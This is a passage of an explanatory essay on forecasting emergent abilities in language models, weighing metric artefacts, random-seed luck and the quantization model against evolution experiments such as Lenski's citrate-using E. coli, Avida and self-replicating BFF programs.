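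They then rescored multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown sudden gains, using the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option, so it changes gradually as that probability changes. The jumps disappeared under the new score, but there were only three such tasks, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that one of them hadn't shown a jump under the original metric either.

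Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden gains in image-processing models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such gains. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, larger networks suddenly seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images. In another experiment, transformers improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of characters right. These experiments show that a metric can create the effect, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The researchers said explicitly that they were not claiming language models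 could never have emergent abilities.

The formula also needs a correction because people often set language models to always output the top-ranked token. A correct token with a probability of 0.4 will then appear every time, provided that no other token is more probable. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) therefore replaces p with the chance that the correct token is among the model's top-ranked choices. This chance also follows a smooth law, and raising it to the power of the answer's length again gives a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

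Evidence from a much larger set of models also favours gradual change. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve. But the sample mixes many families of models with different thresholds, so averaging over them could blur sudden gains within each family. The curves also weren't easy to extrapolate, because some were wavy and scores on three of the harder benchmarks declined above roughly 84 billion parameters.

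### From an explanation to a forecast

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it isn't obvious how much credit 37 deserves. Edit distance can be a particularly poor guide. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. If users need the whole answer to be right, the model does go from useless to useful over a small range of sizes.

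The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergent abilities to an athlete's progress in training in *Emergent abilities and grokking: Fundamental, Mirage, or both?*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. The athlete jumps a little higher each month, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The sudden change matters to anyone who needs the athlete to clear the hurdle, but a coach who measures the height of each jump can still predict it. Wei's point about usefulness is correct, but it doesn't show that sudden gains are unpredictable.

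His other objection is more serious. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly chose their smooth metrics after the jumps had appeared, and finding a smooth curve in old results is much easier than using one to predict new results. Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use a smooth metric to predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Before anyone had trained the large model, a forecast would have to use small models to predict its loss on the task, then convert that loss into a score.

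The conversion can go wrong even if the smooth trend holds. If a forecaster predicts p = 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, the exact-match score on ten tokens is 60% instead of the predicted 35%. The conversion also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is false. A model that gets 90% of sums entirely right and every token wrong in the rest has the same average p as a model whose errors are scattered at random, but its exact-match score is 90% rather than 35%. A forecaster therefore has to know how a model's errors cluster as well as how many it makes, and the clustering may change as models grow.

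Barak argues that some sudden gains are not a mirage. Many real tasks require a series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result, as with the ten tokens. In addition, anyone can list the digits in advance and score each one. But people may not know the steps of a difficult proof or a large computer program until someone has solved the problem, in which case they have no smoothly improving score to track beforehand. Barak concludes that even if people could predict a model's loss exactly, they might not be able to tell which tasks it could solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

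The main weakness in the argument from metrics is that it works best for tasks people already understand well enough to break into parts, and people often do not understand new capabilities that well.

### Gains that stay abrupt under smooth scoring

Some gains remain sudden even when the scoring is gradual. Wei gives the example of a task in which models write words in the phonetic alphabet. Their error in predicting the correct answer, a very smooth measure, has a large kink at one model size, and several scores that give partial credit rise sharply at the same size. He also found tasks on which performance worsens over several increases in size and then rises sharply. The formula p¹⁰ cannot produce that pattern if p rises steadily.

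*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) tested the metric explanation on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, using models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Du and colleagues scored the models at many points during training by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three measures stayed roughly flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This is strong evidence against the claim that all-or-nothing scoring produces the jumps on multiple-choice exams, because the jumps should have vanished under the last two measures, which are smooth.

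More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp gains in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Models below a certain size learned almost nothing from the biographies, and the transition was visible in the loss. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several gradual measures of a model's text, including word length and vocabulary, broke from their trends at the same point in training. Zhao and colleagues' successful and failed runs also still form separate clusters under a smooth score.

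Researchers also disagree somewhat about how sudden a gain must be to count as emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues used a score that divides the range of results by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that they required a value above 100, and argues that this is too strict. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10, which gives a value of only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

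A smooth loss curve could be the sum of many sudden gains, so it doesn't show that each capability improves smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a language model learns separate skills, each all at once, starting with those that the training text requires most often. If the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then once the model has learned n skills, the loss from those it still lacks is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The total loss is therefore a power law plus a constant, much like the scaling law. For example, if α = 1, the missing skills account for about 5.8% of predictions after ten skills and 0.6% after a hundred.

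Schaeffer and colleagues found this hypothesis interesting, and thought that some jumps might be real while others came from the metric. If the hypothesis is correct, a forecaster can use the loss curve to estimate how quickly skills will arrive overall, but predicting when a particular skill will arrive also requires knowing how often that skill is needed to predict the training text.

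## The view that only the odds can be forecast

People who hold this view accept that the outcome of any single run of an optimising process depends partly on luck. But they expect the chances to change in a regular way with the starting conditions, so they would forecast whether a model will learn to add much as meteorologists forecast rain. On this view, "a model of this size has a 60% chance of learning to add" can be the best possible forecast, even for someone who knows everything about a training run except its seed.

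### Random mutations and predictable outcomes

The biological version of this view starts from the large role of chance in evolution. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, lists DNA copying errors, the shuffling of chromosomes before reproduction and meteorite impacts among the events nobody can predict. She compares them to the unpredictable movements of single molecules in a gas whose pressure and temperature can still be predicted. Mutations are random, but selection acts on them over long periods, so their results can be predictable at a higher level.

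The comparison works best when an outcome depends on a great many events. The random variation in an average over n independent events shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so for the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules in a cubic metre of air it is about one part in five trillion. A trait that depends on one rare mutation is not an average over many events, so a forecaster can give only its odds.

The odds of an outcome depend on how precisely it is described. Researchers examined 13 populations of stickleback, a small fish, in which the pelvis had shrunk. Nine had a DNA deletion, each starting and ending in a different place, but all nine deletions affected the same stretch of 488 DNA letters, which switches on a gene called *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis. The other four populations had no deletion there. Nobody could have predicted any of the nine deletions exactly, but a forecaster could have given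 odds of roughly two in three that a deletion would affect that stretch.

The starting point can change such odds without any visible effect. Some mosquitoes resist organophosphate insecticides because one building block of a certain protein has changed from glycine to serine. Several DNA sequences code for glycine, and all of them produce the same protein. In the five species that evolved this resistance, changing one letter of the sequence was enough to produce serine, whereas 12 other species needed two changes. Someone who read the DNA beforehand could have predicted which species were more likely to become resistant.

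Orgogozo therefore considers the important question to be at which level evolution is predictable. More than a billion different RNA molecules can be made from 30 units of two kinds, but computer analysis suggests that they fold into only about 1,000 shapes, so a molecule's shape is far easier to predict than its sequence. A good target for prediction has to be broad enough to cover many cases and precise enough to be informative. Israeli and Goldenfeld's forecast about rule 110 was correct but too imprecise to be useful.

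Estimating odds also requires a record of failures, which biologists often lack. In a catalogue of 1,008 mutations and genes behind evolutionary differences, 111 genes account for 611 of the cases, or 61%. But researchers look first at genes that others have already implicated, and the catalogue leaves out cases where they looked and found nothing, so the 61% doesn't show how often evolution involves one of these genes. Orgogozo concludes that nobody can use the catalogue to calculate how likely a particular genetic change is.

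### Repeating the same training run

Researchers who train small neural networks can count the failures, because they decide how many runs to make. In their addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models of each size that differed only in their random seeds. The models wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units digit, and received hints about the position of each digit. Earlier work had found that transformers with both aids could add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than those in their training data. The researchers varied the number of layers from one to twelve and, separately, the width of each layer.

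A run counted as successful if it got more than 20% of the 40-digit sums right. The share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually with model size, even at the size where the most common score jumped abruptly. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get a score close to the most common one, and so will probably report a sudden gain.

At the smallest size, every model failed on the longer sums. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use.) Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most runs still failed at that size and succeeded only at larger sizes. If language models behave similarly, the first model in a family to show an ability may be much larger than the smallest model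 that could have learned it.

If Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of sudden gains applies here, exact-match scoring created the two clusters. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all the sums. This measure is still harsh, because one bad token determines the score for a whole sum. But it has no cut-off, so a slightly better model always gets a slightly better score. The runs still formed two clusters at the same sizes as under exact match.

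In a second task, the models had to count from one number to another, and the test sequences were twice as long as the longest ones in training. With 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell as the layers became wider and then rose again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout. The shape of the curve also depended on the seed. With the same data and settings, accuracy jumped between two neighbouring sizes for one seed and rose in nearly a straight line for another.

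### The Qwen2.5 experiments

Zhao and colleagues partly re-randomised language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They continued training 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model on each of several mixtures of news articles and practice questions for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Results of the 80 copies on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
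| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Random guessing scores 25%, so a model near 0% is failing to give valid answers. The two clusters therefore mainly reflect whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This is a modest capability, though earlier studies had traced sudden gains on MMLU to learning it.

The researchers repeated the test with a smooth score, the loss on the correct answer, which should have blurred the clusters if scoring alone had produced them. At 10% the copies still formed separate clusters, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that a distribution with a single peak would look so divided. At 5% the loss showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, because all the weak models had accuracy near zero.

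Chance mattered less for a larger model. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, all the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around the guessing level or above. However, the larger model also went through the data five times, compared with twice for the smaller one, so size was not the only difference. The paper gives the number of copies of the larger model as 80 per mixture in the main text but 20 in an appendix.

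Zhao and colleagues suggest that capabilities compete for space in small models, and that the seed influences which of them win. Their evidence comes from settings where competition was likely. The addition and counting models were tiny, and each could be trained on a single graphics chip within hours. The Qwen copies started with nearly all the same parameters, so they differed much less than separate training runs would, and the researchers had chosen mixtures close to the threshold. The experiments show that luck can produce sudden gains, but they don't estimate how many of the gains in large language models came from luck.

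### Four sizes and one run of each

A small calculation shows how steadily rising odds can look like a sudden gain. Suppose that the chance of a run learning some capability is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at four increasing model sizes, and that a developer trains one model of each size. The chance of two failures followed by two successes is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34

About a third of the time, the developer will see an ability that is absent in the two smaller models and present in the two larger ones, as in Wei and colleagues' definition. The jump will appear one size earlier 15% of the time and one size later 23% of the time. In total, 71% of such series contain a single clean jump. If two developers each see one, they will place it at different sizes about 63% of the time, even though they have trained the same models on the same data.

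In another 25% of series, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. A developer seeing this might look for a fault in the larger model, even though the odds of success had risen at every step. The remaining 4% of series contain only failures or only successes.

Someone who knew the odds at the first three sizes could make a reasonable forecast for the fourth. The ratio of successes to failures is 1 to 9, then 3 to 7, then 6 to 4, so it grows by a factor of 3.9 and then 3.5. If it grows by a similar factor again, the chance of success at the fourth size is about 85%, close to the true 90%. But measuring the odds takes many runs, which is why experiments like those of Zhao and colleagues need hundreds of seeds. With ten runs at the smallest size, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail, which would leave no ratio to extrapolate. At the second size, an estimate from ten runs would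 typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and one from 200 runs by about three. A forecast also needs two curves, one for the chance of success and another for how well a successful run performs.

### Many sudden skills in one smooth curve

If luck and sudden gains are common, it may seem odd that the total loss is so regular. The hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, that a model learns separate skills one at a time in order of usefulness, offers an explanation. The paper calls these skills quanta. Suppose that the average loss on a prediction is b if the model lacks the one skill it depends on, and a if the model has that skill. A model with the first n skills then has a loss of

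L = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

where p_k is the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most common skill. Since p_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the sum in brackets is roughly the area under that curve beyond n, which is proportional to n^(−α). The part of the loss above a therefore follows a power law.

For example, take α = 1, a = 1 and b = 3. The most common skill then matters for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The loss is 3 with no skills, 1.12 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred. Learning the hundredth skill gives the model an ability it lacked, which matters to anyone who needs it, but lowers the loss by only about 0.0001, too little to notice on a graph.

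The paper assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times larger holds ten times as many skills. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take more than 4,000 times as many skills and parameters.

The amount of training data is a separate limit on which skills a model can learn. If a model needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it, it needs about 100 million training examples to learn a skill that helps with one in a million. Forecasting addition this way would require counting more than the sums in the training text, since the same skill might also help with receipts or sports results. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea to models that read the same text several times. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so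 the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of distinct text.

### Evidence for separate skills

The clearest support comes from an artificial problem designed to fit the hypothesis. In each of its 500 small tasks, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some tasks came up much more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. On each task the network made no apparent progress for a while and then improved quickly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. However, the theory predicted that the loss would fall over training time with an exponent of 0.29, and the measured exponent was 0.45, because rare tasks took less extra time to learn than expected.

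The pattern is less clear in real language. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several. The paper suggests that most tokens depend on many skills, as human height depends on many genes. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because both sudden and gradual curves would fit it. The researchers called the assumption that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces "probably our riskiest", and acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

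They then tried to find the skills inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and grouped the tokens whose predictions would respond to similar changes in its parameters. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty that the researchers put at 0.2 or more, so the two agree only loosely. On the artificial problem, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

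*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises two further objections. Researchers can identify the skills only after training, and the groups they find often don't match anything a person would call a skill. The hypothesis also usually treats skills as independent, although some probably build on others. For example, carrying a digit is useless to a model that cannot add single digits. If such dependencies are common, a skill's frequency is not enough to predict when a model will learn it, because a fairly common skill may depend on a rare one.

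The original hypothesis also leaves out luck, since frequency alone determines the order in which skills are learned. In the artificial problem, however, the results varied less regularly with network size than with the amount of data, and the researchers thought the random starting values might be influencing which tasks a network learned. Even with luck added, the total loss would stay fairly regular. Suppose a model has an even chance of learning each of 1,000 equally common skills, independently of the others. It will usually learn between about 470 and 530 of them, so its loss will be fairly predictable, but a forecast about any one skill will be no better than a coin toss. This would fit the Qwen copies, whose training losses formed a single hump while their exam results split into clusters.

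### Replies from the other two views

Someone who thinks new capabilities cannot be foreseen could object that a developer normally trains its largest model only once. If a forecaster gives a capability a 60% chance and the model fails to learn it, nobody can tell whether the estimate was wrong or the run was unlucky. Estimates from smaller models help only if the odds change gradually. In the addition experiment the odds rose suddenly from zero, so a forecaster could not have inferred from 200 failed runs with one layer that three layers were enough.

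Forecasting many capabilities at once partly answers this objection. If a forecaster gives 50 capabilities a 60% chance each, about 30 should appear, and a total below 23 or above 37 would suggest that the estimates were poor. But this range assumes that the capabilities appear independently. All 50 come from the same seed, and those that rely on a common component may appear or fail together, so one run provides less evidence than 50 separate runs would.

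Someone who thinks capabilities follow regular trends could reply that luck matters only over a limited range of model sizes. In the four-size example, if the ratio of successes to failures keeps growing by a factor of 3.7 with each step up in size, the chance of failure falls from 10% to about 3% at the next size and below 1% at the one after. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this: successful runs generally became the majority as models grew, and in the counting task the failures disappeared at the largest sizes. A large model may therefore be practically certain to learn two-digit addition.

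Luck still affected some larger models. Some addition models failed even at the largest sizes tested. In the grammar experiment, nearly all three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that required the correct rule. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The smaller models' results were more predictable because they were too limited to learn either rule properly. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models still varied between runs on material unlike their training data. Even if luck eventually stops mattering for each capability, forecasters are usually asked about capabilities that no model has yet, and a new model may be just large enough to have a chance of learning them.

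## What happens when evolution is run again

The three views imply different results if evolution is run again. If new capabilities cannot be foreseen, reruns from the same start should produce different ones. If capabilities follow regular trends, the reruns should mostly produce the same ones. If only the odds can be forecast, a capability should appear in some steady fraction of reruns. Nobody can rerun the history of life, but biologists can rerun evolution in flasks of bacteria, and computer scientists can do it with populations of small programs.

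### Measuring repeatability

Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, defined repeatability as the chance that two independent runs take exactly the same path. If a path has probability p, both runs take it with probability p², so the repeatability R is the sum over all paths:

R = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Lobkovsky and Koonin explain how to calculate the probability of an evolutionary path in the simplest case, where selection is strong and mutations are rare. Each helpful mutation then spreads through the whole population before the next one arises, while neutral and harmful mutations disappear. If k mutations would help at a given step, each has a 1/k chance of coming next, and the probability of a path is the product of these chances.

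Suppose three mutations, A, B and C, together make a bacterium resistant to a drug, and C harms the bacterium unless A is already present. At the start, A and B both help. After A, either B or C can follow, but after B only A can.

| Order of mutations | Probability | Probability squared |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/16 |
| A, C, B | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/16 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/4 |

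R is 3/8, or 37.5%. If C had been helpful from the start, all six orders would have been equally likely and R would have been about 17%, so the restriction on C makes evolution more repeatable. Every run ends with all three mutations, so a forecast of the outcome would always be right, even though two runs usually take different paths.

Roy's real example was a set of five mutations in an *E. coli* gene that together give strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. They can occur in 120 orders, but an earlier study had found that resistance rises at every step in only 18. If every helpful mutation is equally likely to spread, R is 7.8%. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, R is 20.9%. Roy then also allowed neutral mutations to spread, at 1% of the rate of helpful ones. This opened 60 more paths but lowered R only from 7.8% to 7.4%, because the new paths were improbable.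 The number of open paths is therefore a poor guide to how predictable evolution is.

Population size also affects R. *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes* (2010) applies this measure to a case with three possible first mutations. In small populations each is equally likely to come first, so R is 1/3. R approaches 1 as the population grows, because a large population contains all three mutations at once and the best one usually outcompetes the others.

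R treats two nearly identical paths as completely different, so Lobkovsky and Koonin prefer to measure the average distance between paths. In the example above, the orders A, C, B and B, A, C share no intermediate stage, so they are twice as far apart as either is from A, B, C.

In the experiments that Lobkovsky and Koonin reviewed, evolution was much more repeatable when fewer mutations could solve the problem. One team exposed populations of *E. coli* to antibiotics and kept adjusting the dose as resistance rose. For the drug trimethoprim, the mutations were all in one gene or the DNA that controls it, and they appeared in very similar orders. For two other drugs, resistance involved about a dozen genes, and the populations shared few exact mutations. Lobkovsky and Koonin concluded that reruns might resemble the original much more than Gould expected, although their evidence covers only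 short-term evolution in a fixed environment.

### Lenski's twelve populations

The longest-running evolution experiment began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, his team moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of glucose. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population and can later revive these cells to restart evolution from them. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, the populations have passed 70,000 generations.

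Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, examined how fitness had changed over the first 50,000. They measured it by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor, whose fitness is 1 by definition. Then they compared two formulas for fitness w after t generations:

w = 1 + at/(t + b)

w = (1 + bt)^a

The first curve levels off at 1 + a. The other, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. With a = 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in generations eventually raises fitness by about 26%. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the next 30,000 well, while the first curve's predictions were too low.

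This result is good evidence that capabilities follow regular trends. All of the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, remarks that twenty years earlier an evolutionary biologist might have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand. As with the scaling law for loss, the predictions depended heavily on whether the formula included a limit. The test was retrospective, though, because the later measurements already existed when the researchers chose their formulas.

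Fitness probably follows a smooth curve because it combines the effects of many mutations. *Universality and predictability in molecular quantitative genetics* (2013) argues that complex traits are generally predictable even when the DNA changes behind them are not. But a fitness curve doesn't show what the bacteria can do, so no one could have used it to predict the most famous event in the experiment.

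### The population that began to use citrate

The medium also contains citrate, which keeps iron dissolved. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes the one population that began to feed on it, the case Conway Morris played down. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) dates the first weak citrate users to around generation 31,000. By generation 33,000, stronger citrate users had made the population several times larger.

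Roy's measure is not very useful for such a rare event. If each population has a 1-in-12 chance of gaining the ability, two populations will agree about 85% of the time, nearly always because neither has it. A forecaster who predicted that none of the twelve populations would gain the ability to use citrate would have been right about eleven of them but missed the most interesting result.

The long wait had two possible explanations. The necessary mutation might be extremely rare, and so could have happened in any population at any time. Or it might be less rare but useful only in cells that already carried certain other mutations. Zachary Blount, who worked in Lenski's laboratory, used the frozen samples to find out which was right. If the mutation was simply rare, restarting evolution from an early sample should produce citrate users as often as restarting from a late one.

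Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion from 60 early clones (cultures each grown from one cell). Later clones did produce some. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, Blount ran three separate sets of replays, and in each of them citrate users evolved much more often from later samples.

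Finding none in 8.4 trillion cells means the ancestor's rate was probably below one in 2.8 trillion, but not necessarily zero. The early failures show that the population's history had raised the odds of the ability evolving. In Beatty's terms the outcome depended on history, but it also depended on chance, since most replays from late samples still failed.

### Potentiation, actualisation and refinement

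Lenski's group divides the origin of the ability into three stages. Potentiation is the build-up of mutations that make a later change possible or useful without producing the new ability themselves. Actualisation is the mutation that first produces the ability, often in a weak form. Refinement covers the later mutations that improve it.

*E. coli* already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was active only without oxygen. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, found that a stretch of DNA containing *citT* had been copied and the copy was next to a promoter, a DNA sequence that switches on the gene beside it. This promoter works in oxygen, so the bacteria could now take in citrate. At least three lineages had coexisted in the population for more than 10,000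 generations before this happened in one of them.

The protein exports a molecule of succinate, another useful food, for each citrate it brings in. A later mutation increased the activity of *dctA*, a gene for a protein that recovers succinate from outside the cell. This mutation was part of refinement and made feeding on citrate much more efficient.

Potentiation is harder to explain. *E. coli* releases acetate as it feeds on glucose, and some cells in this population had adapted to feed on the acetate. Turner and colleagues think this adaptation changed their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one of the mutations involved, which affected *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. The mutation helped the bacteria grow on acetate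 and helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction.

Competition may also explain some of the delay. Early in the experiment, many mutations with large benefits were still available, so bacteria that gained only a slight advantage from citrate would probably have lost out to bacteria with one of those mutations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the ability to use citrate could evolve only if the population kept its potential to adapt until this competition eased. A forecaster who looked only for the *citT* mutation would therefore have missed much of what determined how likely the ability was to evolve.

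### The same ability within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, at the University of Idaho, thought that Lenski's conditions, rather than the bacteria's history, had caused the delay. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), they predicted that *E. coli* would quickly gain the ability to use citrate, through the same kinds of mutation, if citrate were the main way to keep growing. The prediction had some support from a 1982 experiment on another nutrient, in which citrate users had appeared by accident after 14 days.

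In some flasks, the researchers gave the bacteria only citrate. In others, they added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, and moved 1% of the culture to fresh medium every week instead of every day. The cells used up the added food early in the week, so any that could feed on citrate had several days to outgrow the rest. The team obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within 12 generations. DNA sequencing of four showed extra copies of *citT* and *dctA* and rearrangements that gave *citT* a new promoter. Bacteria without a working *citT* gene never gained the ability to feed on citrate.

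Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the rarity of aerobic citrate use in Lenski's experiment was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". They also objected to calling it a major innovation, since the bacteria had activated an existing gene and no new gene function had evolved. It was still a new capability, but someone who knew the genome could have named it in advance.

Defenders of Lenski's interpretation can reply that the Idaho team changed the environment and did not compare early and late samples. Its results therefore show that direct selection makes citrate use more likely to evolve, but they don't contradict Blount's finding that history made it more likely under Lenski's conditions. Turner and colleagues still describe the ability as historically contingent, and their explanation concerns whether using citrate was beneficial in a daily cycle based on glucose.

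The Idaho results also give some evidence that the starting strain matters. At the citrate concentration Lenski used, over nine weeks, 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, a common laboratory strain, produced citrate users, but only 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's own strain did. Five of those six had glycerol as the added food, and only one had glucose, as in Lenski's experiment. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, attribute the difficulty to an extra mutation needed by the group of strains that Lenski's bacteria belong to. This is a reasonable objection to treating the long wait as typical of *E. coli*, but if the outcome depends on the starting strain, it still depends on history. They also note that no other population in Lenski's experiment has gained the ability in the roughly twenty years since the first one did.

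The two sides therefore disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Changing the environment changed the forecast from "almost never" to "probably within a few months".

### Rewarding the intermediate steps in Avida

Computer experiments make it easier to change one condition and keep everything else the same. In the Avida system, short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space and running time. Researchers start it with a hand-written program that can already copy itself (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024, *Computational Life*). Programs that also perform certain calculations get more running time, and so make more copies.

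In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study EQU, a function that compares two strings of 0s and 1s and marks the positions where they match. The ancestor could not perform any logic functions. In 50 runs, the researchers rewarded EQU and eight simpler logic functions, with larger rewards for the harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of these runs. In another 50 runs they rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. If EQU had still had a 46% chance of evolving in each run, the chance of 50 failures would have been less than one in a trillion.

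The first program to perform EQU in each successful run differed from its parent by only one or two mutations. Someone who tested only for EQU would have seen a sudden gain. But the program differed from the original ancestor by many mutations, and EQU relied on many of those too. In one population that the team traced in detail, EQU first appeared 111 steps along the line of descent. It was usually built from parts of simpler functions, although no particular simpler function was essential, and in some cases a harmful mutation was a necessary step.

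A forecaster who knew that the researchers rewarded EQU could have named it as a possible outcome, and would have had good reason to think it more likely on learning that they also rewarded simpler functions. But even with identical rewards and the same ancestor, EQU evolved only about half the time, much as training runs can differ when only the random seed changes.

### Self-replicators from random code

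Avida cannot show how the first replicator arises, because researchers supply one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes, in a simple language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy bytes, and create loops. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte program, ran it and split it in two again. Programs could therefore overwrite themselves and their partners. The researchers set no goal or reward.

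They detected a takeover by measuring how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies is very repetitive. They also tried two other languages.

| Soup | Time allowed | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| BFF | 128 epochs | 3 of 1,000 |
| BFF | 16,000 epochs | About 40% of 1,000 |
| BFF without random mutations, with a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 epochs | About 50% of 1,000 |
| BFF with one hand-written replicator added | 128 epochs | 22% of 1,000 |
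| A version of Forth | 1,000 epochs | Nearly all of 1,000 |
| SUBLEQ | Billions of program runs | None |

A replicator can appear in the soup without taking over. When a working replicator was added, it usually failed to spread, because another program or a random mutation could destroy it while it was still rare.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, rather than from random starting code or mutations. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, challenge this. They built a detector in BFF that runs a program against random partners for several generations and checks whether its bytes survive. This let them find the first replicator directly instead of waiting for a takeover. In a slightly different version of BFF, the first replicator appeared after an average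 of about 2.5 million interactions, or about 5 million program changes, since each interaction changes two programs.

The team then generated programs at random, without letting them interact, and counted how many it had to test before finding a replicator. With uniformly random bytes, it had to test 29 million programs, about six times as many as in the soup. When half the bytes were instructions, 450,000 were enough. The number fell to 94,000 when the team also made the byte value 64 more common, which helps a program point its copying instruction at the start of its partner. Random mutation also did well with a suitable mix of bytes. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although replicators needed it to spread. When the team blocked programs from building up long sequences out of earlier copies, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

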